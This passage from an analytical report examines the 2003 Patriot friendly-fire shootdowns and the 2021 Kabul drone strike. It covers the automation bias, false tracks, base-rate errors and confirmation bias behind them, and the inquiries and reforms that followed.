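According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army lessons-learned briefing after the shootdowns judged electronic identification to have "low reliability" and urged units to use "procedural methods" instead, meaning tactics and agreed ways of operating. The loss of ZG710 shows the limit of that advice, because Main was already following the procedures. They can identify an aircraft only if the battery knows them and can see that the aircraft is complying.

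### British and American findings

US Central Command announced its findings on 14 May 2004, the same day the British summary appeared. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the command's investigators found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined. Central Command officials said a failure in the aircraft's transponder had led the Patriot system to misidentify it.

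The British agreed that the crew had followed their rules but, unlike the Americans, treated those rules as part of the cause. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame and the rules were not robust enough for a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. Five of the board's eight factors concern the Patriot battery and how the US Army had prepared it. The American announcement, at least as the press service reported it, named one cause, which was on the British aircraft.

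The two sides differ partly because they were answering different questions. A finding of no negligence means that the crew behaved as the Army required, but it leaves open whether the Army required the right thing. The Americans could clear the crew and still have to explain the requirements. Postol asked why the Army had let a unit that could not speak directly to its battalion headquarters engage targets at all.

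The board had little power over the American factors. It recommended that the US investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up. Most of the practical changes the ministry listed were British. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of failure.

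In October 2006 an Oxford coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticised the siting of the battery so close to a busy flight path, BBC News reported. He also said that its crew had been inadequately trained, whereas the board had described them as "fully trained". Both descriptions could be true if the crew had completed an inadequate course, and the board's criticism of the training suggests they had.

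### Whether this was automation bias

The crew acted on a wrong alert from a machine, which is automation bias in the plain sense, but the term usually suggests that an operator could have made a better check and relied on the machine instead. The Patriot crew made the check available to them. They had been trained to believe the label and fire early, and because their communications suite was missing, they had almost nothing to check the label against.

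*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the best account of how this came about. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In his view, the crews in both fatal shootdowns "did what they had been trained to do". Before the war, the Army's own position was to trust the system without question, and its board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even with a person at the controls.

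He also reports that investigators identified "automation misuse" by Patriot crews, meaning unwarranted reliance on the machine, as a major contributor. This fits his account of the training only if the Army was mainly responsible for the misuse. A crew with no tendency to over-trust computers would probably also have fired if it had the same orders, training and equipment, so a psychological bias in the operators isn't needed to explain the launch, although it may have been present. Warning the crew about automation bias would have done little good unless the Army had also allowed them to wait and given them other evidence to consult.

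It is less clear whether a sceptical crew could have recognised that the label was wrong. The speed difference Postol described might have revealed the error, but the published findings do not establish what speed the crew saw or whether they knew which missiles Iraq had. An operator who had rarely practised with false alarms would not have known how to recognise one.

The other mechanisms explain less. Nothing published suggests that anyone misread a display, as scenario fulfilment would require. Expectation bias is possible in wartime, but the crew were looking for ballistic missiles, and the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The crew were under time pressure, with only a minute to decide, and their training to engage early discouraged them from using all of it.

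## The second Patriot shootdown and the reviews of its automation

Two more friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot followed within ten days of the Tornado's loss. On 24 March 2003, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but caused no US casualties, Central Command said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. A Patriot computer had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile the day before.

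Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, he said the pilot had done the right thing. Recognising the radar as American might not have reassured the pilot much, since a Patriot had just destroyed an allied aircraft. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without giving a source, that the battery's crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic.

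### A missile track over Karbala

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Near Karbala, in central Iraq, a US Patriot battery fired two missiles at what its crew believed was an Iraqi ballistic missile. The missiles destroyed White's aircraft and killed him.

Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of its investigation. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, the crew of another battery nearer the front detected it and concluded that it was heading for them and the unit they were defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting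 the same hostile missile". The summary did not explain why the aircraft had looked like a missile.

Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied both shootdowns, says there was no ballistic missile and blames electromagnetic interference for the track. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse, so a stray signal from another radar can make its computer plot an object that does not exist. The battery fired PAC-3 missiles, a new type that switches on a seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. In Hawley's account, the seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's aircraft, which happened to be there.

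Theodore Postol, an MIT critic of Patriot, gave some support to this. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), he said that interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the friendly jets, whose paths were very different from those of the supposed targets. An interceptor should not need such corrections if the computer has tracked the right object and merely mislabelled it.

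A mislabelled aircraft and a false track need different checks. An aircraft's speed should reveal the error, since a ballistic missile flies much faster. A false track might have a missile's speed as well as its symbol, and then nothing on the crew's own screen would contradict it. The most detailed account of the crew's side comes from Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had been living with the battalion before the shootdown. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) relies on unnamed sources for the night itself. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position, and that the battery's missiles launched before anyone could open the display that gives a track's speed. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay the engagement to find out which error had occurred.

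On either account, the batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than the operators thought. If interference between radars created the track, several radars could display it for the same reason, so their reports would not be independent.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before any launch. Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

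On 2 April the tactical director, who ran the engagement from the battalion's command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a shot. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired without another order.

The Washington Post's report says that the command centre ordered the launch, which suggests the opposite of what the director intended. Hawley's version is more convincing because it explains how an order could cause a launch without being a launch order, and because his team had read documents from the boards of inquiry. Riggs's sources also described an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automated launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated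 standard launch procedures, but the summary did not say which.

The standby arrangement, which looked like an added human check, in practice turned a routine order to prepare into the decision to fire. The man who gave the order thought he could still decide whether to fire. His confusion about the system's mode would have been dangerous even if he had doubted the track.

An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias because he doubted the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

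### The crews that held their fire

Other Patriot crews saw false missiles and did not shoot. Riggs's sources said that on the same night a battery about 100 miles to the south had orders to fire on the other F/A-18, whose symbol had changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. Its officers waited, examined the flight data and held fire. They were further from the front and had more time. The next day, the battery near Karbala had lost contact with the command centre when fifteen ballistic missiles appeared on its screen at once. Its crew had authority to shoot but let the tracks pass because they no longer trusted the system.

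These accounts come from one reporter, but he had seen the same problem in Kuwait. Before the invasion, a contractor from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. According to an internal Army briefing, a battery in Jordan had seen them before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

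According to White's father, no one had told the pilots either. White did know about the Tornado, and shortly before his death he wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

### The Defense Science Board's review

In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the US defense secretary independent advice, published a short summary of its classified report on Patriot in the war. The task force judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and had destroyed eight and probably the ninth.

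The task force was much more critical about the friendly-fire incidents. It found that encrypted Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. If friendly aircraft often failed to respond, the Tornado's silence was even weaker evidence that it was an enemy. Better IFF would probably have helped White less than the Tornado's crew, because a false track has no transponder.

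The task force also found that the main air defence systems lacked a common picture of the sky. These included Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and AWACS, the radar aircraft that track friendly flights. The communication links were inadequate, as was the ability to match one sensor's tracks with another's. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". However, White's death shows that links between similar radars can also spread an error. Contact with their command centre made the battery crews near Karbala more certain of the misidentification. They needed information from a different kind of sensor, or from somebody who knew where the Navy's aircraft were.

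The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. The task force thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes an unclassified extract from the full report that asks for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.

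John Pike, who directed the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, called the unclassified findings "pretty vague", and they do leave the software faults unexplained. Raytheon's spokesman correctly pointed out that two of the main shortfalls the report identified went beyond Patriot, but the third was Patriot's own software, displays and operating philosophy.

### Why a rare mistake mostly hits friends

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days the task force examined, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The task force gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, though these figures give about 4,556 to 1.

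Suppose that the computer recognises all nine missiles and mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. It judges 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly, yet it reports 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so 82 per cent of its missile reports are friendly aircraft. The share falls as the error rate falls:

| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | False reports in 41,000 flights | Share of missile reports that are false |
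|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row matches the war's outcome. US Patriot units made eleven engagements, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which Hawley calls unacceptable. The same two errors amount to one for every 20,500 flights, which would seem like excellent reliability if measured only against flights.

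Many batteries could also see the same flight, and each sighting was another chance for an error. If all 60 or so Patriot fire units had seen every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. At an error rate of one in a million, they would have mistaken a flight for a missile two or three times. The Defense Science Board also put the possible observations in the millions and concluded that even very unlikely failures could kill friendly crews.

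The table leaves out false tracks caused by interference, which may have been far more common. Riggs reported hundreds of them. Even if there were only 200, fewer than one missile track in twenty was real, and Patriot crews must have held fire on nearly all the false ones.

Whether to fire depends on the harm each error would do as well as on the chance that the label is right. By the rule for weighing the two errors, a commander who considers a missile strike on his troops nine times worse than the loss of a friendly aircraft should fire when the chance of a real missile exceeds one in ten. With an error rate of one in 1,000, that chance is 18 per cent, so he would fire, even though the target would be a friendly aircraft about four times in five.

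The remedy is independent evidence, such as a speed check. If the check cleared 99 out of 100 mislabelled aircraft and never cleared a real missile, the 41 false reports would fall to about 0.4, and about 96 per cent of the remaining missile reports would be correct. A report from a second radar with the same fault would barely improve the odds.

### Hawley on supervising a machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system, and watching Patriot crews train and operate.

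Hawley argues that automation changes an operator's job from controlling a system to watching it, which people do badly. Their attention fades when nothing unusual happens for hours. After the system has been right for weeks, they stop making sensible checks because these seem pointless. They also get less practice in judging tracks for themselves, so their skill declines. If the system then makes a mistake, they notice it late and first have to work out what is going on. So the unusual cases that most need a person's judgement reach people who are poorly prepared for them.

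Automation can also increase the need for training, although its buyers commonly believe otherwise. To overrule the software, an operator has to understand how it assigns labels and what it will do next. Hawley does not think simulators solve this easily, because the extreme situations where intervention matters are difficult to train for.

Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to confuse with a target. Patriot worked lower down, among aircraft. When the Army first fielded it, units had guidance not to use the automatic mode, but crews used it against fast Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it because of its apparent success. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's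 investigators told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley more modestly says that specialists can predict the kinds of error well, but not when or how often they will happen.

Hawley's account fits the Tornado shootdown better than the one near Karbala. If Riggs is right, the soldiers near Karbala were neither bored nor complacent. They had seen false missiles for weeks, and their battalion commander had angrily demanded an explanation from Raytheon. Lack of expertise explains White's death better than lack of vigilance, since the tactical director misjudged what the system would do with his order. Hawley also bases his explanation on reconstructions of two disasters. Comparing them with the battery that held its fire the same night would have been a harder test.

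### Why a human approver may not be a check

American policy required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley complains that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the requirement. A person who sees only the computer's symbol has no grounds for disagreeing with it, and if he approves everything, his approval does not reduce the error rate.

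White's death is a stronger example than the Tornado's loss because more people were involved. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had looked at the track, and somebody had to bring a launcher to ready before anything could fire. But they were all judging the same track, and the person who gave the last order before the launch did not know it was the last. The officers to the south were a useful check because they had time, looked at other data, and were willing to delay despite an order to launch.

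### What the Army changed

Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign its procedures so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it raise the expertise of its crews. The Army's own board had called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley wanted instructors to give trainees difficult cases that stretched their understanding of the system, and to let trust develop through experience, so that crews would learn when the software was reliable and when to look more closely. He also wanted developers to test prototypes with expert operators while they could still change the design.

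The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps its most important change. It added oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the system's labels. It also tested a software update meant to address many of the problems from the war.

By 2017, however, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient, and the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

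The most drastic change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units. After White's death, it barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to get permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so it never became clear how much harm the restriction could have done.

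### Aegis, and Patriot crews in 2025

On Aegis ships, the Navy left more of the identification and firing to people. Patriot's software in 2003 classified aircraft and, in automatic mode, could fire based on that classification. On USS Vincennes, the crew had identified aircraft themselves and the captain had turned the firing key. The Navy's practice gave people more chances to stop mistakes but also to make them, as when crew members wrongly reported that the airliner was descending.

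Selective automation, which would reserve automatic firing for ballistic missiles and leave decisions about aircraft to people, is still a sensible idea. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to control each shot. But this approach works only if the system can tell a missile from an aircraft or a false detection. The batteries near Karbala were already in an automatic mode meant for ballistic missiles, and it did not protect White.

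On 23 June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated the attack without casualties among their forces, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked his audience to imagine being the tactical director, a lieutenant aged 25 or 26, after years of deployments spent waiting for such a day.

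Caine meant this as praise, and the crews deserved it. But he was describing the job that worried Vane in 2004, in which a junior officer waits for a long time and then has a few minutes to make the right decisions. The battle tested whether the crews could stop real missiles. It is weak evidence of how they would handle a false track, or a friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled as a missile.

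## The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white car in the courtyard of a house in Kabul. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The Patriot crews of 2003 had at most about a minute to decide and saw only a symbol on a screen. The Americans who killed Ahmadi had watched him on video for eight hours, and they mistook his ordinary working day for preparations for a bombing.

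### A white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people before withdrawing from the country. The bomber belonged to ISIS-K, the Islamic State group's Afghan branch, and American commanders expected another attack.

At a briefing on 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, said that in the 36 hours before the strike, leaders at the airport and in the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, including rockets, suicide vests and car bombs (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of it matched the drone surveillance and some conflicted with it. A strike cell is the team that watches a target, weighs the intelligence and decides whether to fire. This one worked from Qatar, according to Air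 & Space Forces Magazine.

A recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. This hardly narrowed the search, because Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and often appear in threat reports, as a former US official pointed out in Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. The strike cell therefore relied on a second clue, a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K planners. On the morning of 29 August, it had as many as six MQ-9 Reaper armed surveillance drones watching the compound. A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52.

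A car that common will turn up at almost any house in the city sooner or later, so the match was evidence only if the drones were watching the right house, and they probably weren't. A New York Times investigation, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*, found that Ahmadi had stopped that morning at the home of his boss, the country director of Nutrition and Education International. The director's family told a reporter they had lived there for 40 years.

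McKenzie maintained that the compound was "very definitely associated with ISIS-K", because rockets came from there the next day. Later in the same briefing he said they came from "near" it, and the Times also placed the launch site close to the director's home. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who investigated the strike, thought the intelligence was probably sound but that the analysts had linked it to the wrong house and car. The accounts are compatible if ISIS-K was active in the neighbourhood but not in that house.

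### The same day in two versions

The military and the reporters largely agree about where the car went but disagree about what its movements meant. Security cameras at the aid group's office recorded Ahmadi's arrival at 9:35, the time McKenzie gave.

| Time | What happened | The strike cell's reading | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A man at the watched house handed over a bag | A contact with ISIS-K, and a computer bag like the one used in the airport bombing | Ahmadi's boss had asked him to collect a laptop from his home |
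| 11:19 | Three men unloaded bags and jugs from the boot | A match for a report, received at about that time, that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | The men were at their own office; the jugs were probably the containers that Ahmadi later filled |
| 12:11 to 1:27 | The car stopped in the city centre | One of a series of suspicious moves | Colleagues went to a police station to ask the Taliban for permission to give food to refugees |
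| 2:00 to 3:47 | Men loaded the boot at the office | Explosives | Ahmadi filled containers with water for his family, because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped |
| 4:51 | A man approached the car in a courtyard | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin Naser was greeting him at home |

Ahmadi's companions were colleagues who shared the car to and from work. At 9:05 he picked up a man with a bag, and in the late afternoon he dropped off three passengers one by one. One of them got out a few hundred metres from the watched house, so the car seemed to have returned to where the suspected plot began. Dropping off his colleagues left Ahmadi alone in the car, as a suicide bomber might be. He lived near the airport, so his journey home brought the car closer to it than it had been all day.

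By McKenzie's times, the car spent about 290 of the 481 minutes before the strike at the aid group's office or the city-centre stop. That is a normal working day, but little of it is visible from the air, so the few minutes when men carried things counted for more.

American officials also told the Times that they had intercepted communications between the car and the supposed safe house that directed the car to make several stops, but they did not release the messages. Ahmadi's boss phoned him at about 8:45 about the laptop, but from the office, so that call does not fully explain the claim.

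### How one reading supported the next

The analysts suspected the car because it had come from that house, so the computer bag looked to them like part of an attack. When the report about a cell leader and his supplies arrived, men from the car were unloading bags and jugs. The report may have been true of somebody else, but the analysts already had a suspect. They then took the containers loaded that afternoon for explosives, and so thought a drive towards the airport was the start of an attack. They took the man in the courtyard for a conspirator because he greeted the driver.

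Each of these judgements depended on the one before, so together they were much weaker evidence of danger than half a dozen independent signs would have been. If the analysts were wrong about the house, they had almost no evidence left.

An invented example shows how much the interpretation of the same events can change an estimate. Suppose that analysts put the chance that a car carries a bomb at 1 per cent, and then see five ambiguous events. If a commuter is as likely as a bomber to produce each event, the chance stays at 1 per cent. If the analysts judge each event twice as likely to come from a bomber, the chance rises to 24 per cent. If their growing suspicion leads them to judge each event four times as likely to come from a bomber, it reaches 91 per cent.

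To avoid this, an analyst has to ask how often the same event happens around cars that nobody suspects. Men in Kabul often carried computer bags to work, and in a neighbourhood without water deliveries they had good reason to load heavy containers into a car. Longer surveillance doesn't help an analyst who skips this question, because it only adds more ambiguous events to interpret as suspicious.

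McKenzie told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", because the cell had followed the car for eight hours and compared what it saw with the intelligence. Later in the briefing he said "extreme time pressure" had prevented the cell from building a pattern of life, a record of someone's routine over a longer period. Both statements can be true, because the cell watched the car for a long time but only on one day, which was not enough to show whether the driver made the same trip every day.

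Some checks did not require a pattern of life, however. McKenzie said "we now know" that the compound where the car arrived at 9:35 included the office of an American aid group. The strike cell had more than seven hours to find that out. It could not send soldiers to look because US forces had not left the airport, but a list of aid groups' addresses would have raised a serious doubt.

The strike also failed to protect the airport. The strike cell killed harmless people while nobody watched the car it was looking for, if that car existed. McKenzie said his forces had tracked nobody else as closely because they lacked the resources. General Said conceded in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* that they "never ended up tracking the actual Toyota Corolla".

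### Two minutes in the courtyard

Ahmadi backed into his courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport, at 4:51, and the missile hit the car at 4:53. The cell had watched the car all day but had only those two minutes to check who was near it in the courtyard.

Officials told the Times that the drone operator scanned the courtyard quickly, saw one adult man and therefore judged with "reasonable certainty" that no women, children or other noncombatants would die. The tactical commander decided to strike. American rules for many other drone strikes required the higher standard of "near certainty". Relatives said that several children had come out to meet Ahmadi and were sitting in the car as he backed it in.

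Said found that the drone's video showed a child about two minutes before the launch. He told Stars and Stripes that this was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking for it. According to Just Security, he also told the Times that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before the launch. The strike cell had reported two men, one inside the car and one outside.

The strike cell's task included looking for children, though somebody watching live and thinking about a bomb could easily have missed a child who was hard to see. Just Security's contributor asked why, after two decades of criticism that such strikes killed children, no trained person was there to look for them. He cited reports by CNN and the Times that CIA analysts had indications of children before the strike, but were not in the same place as the strike cell, and their warning did not reach the operators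 in time.

McKenzie said the cell fired when it did because the car was stationary, which reduced the danger to civilians, and could have reached the airport in moments. The dilemma was real, because a moving car on a crowded street is harder to hit and surrounded by more people. But the car would have needed some minutes to drive three kilometres of city streets, and the drone could have seen it leave. The cell could probably have watched the courtyard a little longer, at some risk, and would likely have seen more children.

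The cell's mistake continued after the launch. The missile produced a much larger fireball than anyone expected. This was the analysts' only test of their theory, and before anyone had examined the courtyard, officials took it as proof that the car had contained explosives. McKenzie's investigators later decided that the most likely cause of the fireball was gas from a propane tank just behind the car, although they could not rule out a small amount of explosive. Experts consulted by the Times saw no collapsed walls, no destroyed vegetation and only one dent in the gate, which suggested a single shock wave.

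### The inspector general's findings

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin directed a further investigation, and Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall ordered Said to carry it out. Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His full report is classified. The public received a briefing on 3 November and a one-page summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

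He concluded that "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" had caused the deaths, and found no violation of law, including the law of war. The people involved sincerely believed they were stopping an imminent attack, and he found their use of the rules of engagement understandable given what they knew. By confirmation bias he meant that the strike cell interpreted the intelligence as evidence of a threat when it could have interpreted it as harmless.

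The communication failures happened because the teams operating the drones and supporting the cell could give the cell extra context only through a secure chat system. A doubt typed into a chat window is easy to overlook, and the cell was tracking several vehicles and threats at once.

Said recommended that strike cells have procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, that they share more information among themselves and with their supporting teams, and that the military review how it checks for civilians before a strike. He limited all three recommendations to defensive strikes under time pressure in cities. He argued that a typical strike on a terrorist suspect draws on days of information.

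### What officials suspected and what they said

In January 2023 the Times obtained 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's first investigation through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. It had obtained the drone footage through an earlier lawsuit, as News4Jax's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022) reported.

The pages include statements by nine witnesses. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, six of them said they learned shortly after the strike that it might have killed civilians. One heard about 20 minutes after the missile hit, and another after about 25 minutes. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead.

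The military gave the public a different account. On the day of the strike, a Central Command spokesman said the command was assessing possible civilian casualties but had "no indications at this time". He also said that significant secondary explosions showed a "substantial amount of explosive material" in the car. The next day Major General Hank Taylor told reporters that the drone had hit "a vehicle known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat", according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021). On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed an ISIS facilitator. He acknowledged that "others were killed", Business Insider reported.

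After the Times published its findings, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told a Senate hearing that he did not know whether the dead man was an aid worker or an ISIS-K operative, according to Democracy Now!. McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike.

The spokesman may have spoken before the analysts reached their conclusion, and McKenzie said that the command had acknowledged possible civilian deaths about six hours after the strike. These points defend the Pentagon's statements on the first day better than those in the following weeks. The released pages damage the Pentagon's account of civilian deaths, but they are much weaker evidence that officials knew Ahmadi was innocent, because a commander could believe that the missile had killed both a bomber and some children. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the family, accused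 the Pentagon of keeping up "false and incendiary allegations" for 19 days. The allegations were false, but the evidence is at least as consistent with officials trusting an unproven story as with officials lying about Ahmadi.

An institution that believes a strike succeeded has little reason to look for evidence that it failed. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, told The Intercept that the military changed its account only because outside investigators dug deeper than it had. McKenzie said his investigation began within 24 hours and used the Times's work along with the command's own resources. The command might have reached the truth anyway, but it had nobody in Kabul, where reporters could talk to the family and the aid group.

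### Whether the diagnosis excused the system

Critics objected that Said had described a weakness in the people involved but had not addressed the methods that put them in that position. A Just Security contributor, who had defended the professionalism of drone crews since leaving government, found it hard to understand why the military had no system for correcting such a familiar error. The strike cell apparently did not know that Ahmadi had visited an aid group's office. Six years earlier, an American aircrew in Afghanistan had failed to use a no-strike list properly and attacked a hospital, killing more than 40 doctors and patients.

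He also asked how the military decides who is a combatant. It apparently counted Naser as one because he stood next to Ahmadi, so the mistake about Ahmadi led to a mistake about Naser. If officers mistook a burning gas tank for a bomb in Kabul, they might have made the same mistake after strikes in remote places that no reporter visited.

Zenko accepted that fear of another attack had primed people to see a car bomb and encouraged mental shortcuts. But he thought that inquiries had made similar recommendations after many earlier incidents and that the military never examined its real problem, the intelligence behind the strikes.

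Said answered that this strike was unique. The cell had hours instead of days, a bombing had just killed 13 of its colleagues, and it had no intelligence from people on the ground. He said the mistakes were honest and the cell's conclusions were "not unreasonable" given its information. The Pentagon's summary added that what is clear now was "understandably less so in real-time".

That answer is persuasive about the individuals but less so about the methods. Few people could watch a suspected bomber approach a crowded airport and calmly reconsider the whole day's evidence. Days of surveillance might have revealed Ahmadi's routine, but analysts who had started at the wrong house could also have spent those days collecting more errands that looked suspicious. Strikes planned with more time also require analysts to know where aid groups work and to interpret explosions correctly.

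Confirmation bias accurately describes what happened after 8:52, but it doesn't explain why the intelligence led the analysts to that house, why they had no usable list of aid offices, or why a warning about children arrived too late. Better reasoning by the analysts would not have fixed these problems.

### A dissenting reviewer

According to Just Security, Said proposed red-teaming, the remedy aimed most directly at confirmation bias. A red team argues against the prevailing view. In a strike cell, it could be one analyst who follows the same target but has to make the best case that the person is harmless. Said intended his recommendations to provide a better cross-check, so that someone would ask, "what else could it be?"

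A reviewer in the Kabul case would have been most useful in the morning, because one who joined only for the final decision would have had two minutes. When the car reached the aid group's office, he could have asked who used the building and why a bomber would spend nearly two hours there. He could also have predicted that a harmless driver would stay at work, run an errand and go home, and checked that prediction as the day went on. By 4:51 Ahmadi had done almost exactly that.

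The US Navy had already tested a similar idea in its crystal-ball training, and the officers who took the training noticed more conflicting evidence. That result is encouraging, but it comes from training exercises, and nobody has shown that a dissenter in a strike cell would save lives.

The reviewer would also need his own information and authority. If he saw only the same video and threat reports as the strike cell, his agreement would add little, just as a second Patriot battery would add little by looking at the same false track. He would need to be able to consult lists of protected buildings, call the CIA analysts, and delay a launch while somebody answered his question. If he objected to every strike, the cell would learn to ignore him. He need not slow strikes much, since he could do most of his work during the hours of watching, but a doubt raised at the last moment would sometimes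 give a real bomber time to escape.

### Discipline, payments and relocation

Said left punishment to commanders, who he noted could retrain people, fire them or withdraw their credentials. "I didn't eliminate the possibility of accountability," he said. On 13 December 2021 the Pentagon announced that the two senior commanders who had reviewed his report had made no recommendations about accountability, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kabul airstrike*. One of them was McKenzie, who was a poor choice to judge the matter because he had publicly said in September that he was "fully responsible" for the strike.

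The outcome was typical. *US drone strikes killed thousands of civilians* (Inayatullah, 2021) summarises a Times study of Pentagon records on civilian deaths in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. None of the records the Times received included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

In September, McKenzie said the United States was considering ex gratia payments, which a government makes without admitting that it owes them. In October, the Pentagon offered the family condolence payments, without announcing a sum, and promised to help relatives and the aid group's employees move to the United States.

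By August 2022 only 11 of the 144 people whom the government had promised to help relocate had reached the United States, a lawyer for the family told the Washington Examiner. Another 32 were still in Afghanistan, which suggests that about 100 had left but not completed the journey. Ahmadi and Naser had both applied for resettlement in the United States before the strike.

### The civilian-harm action plan

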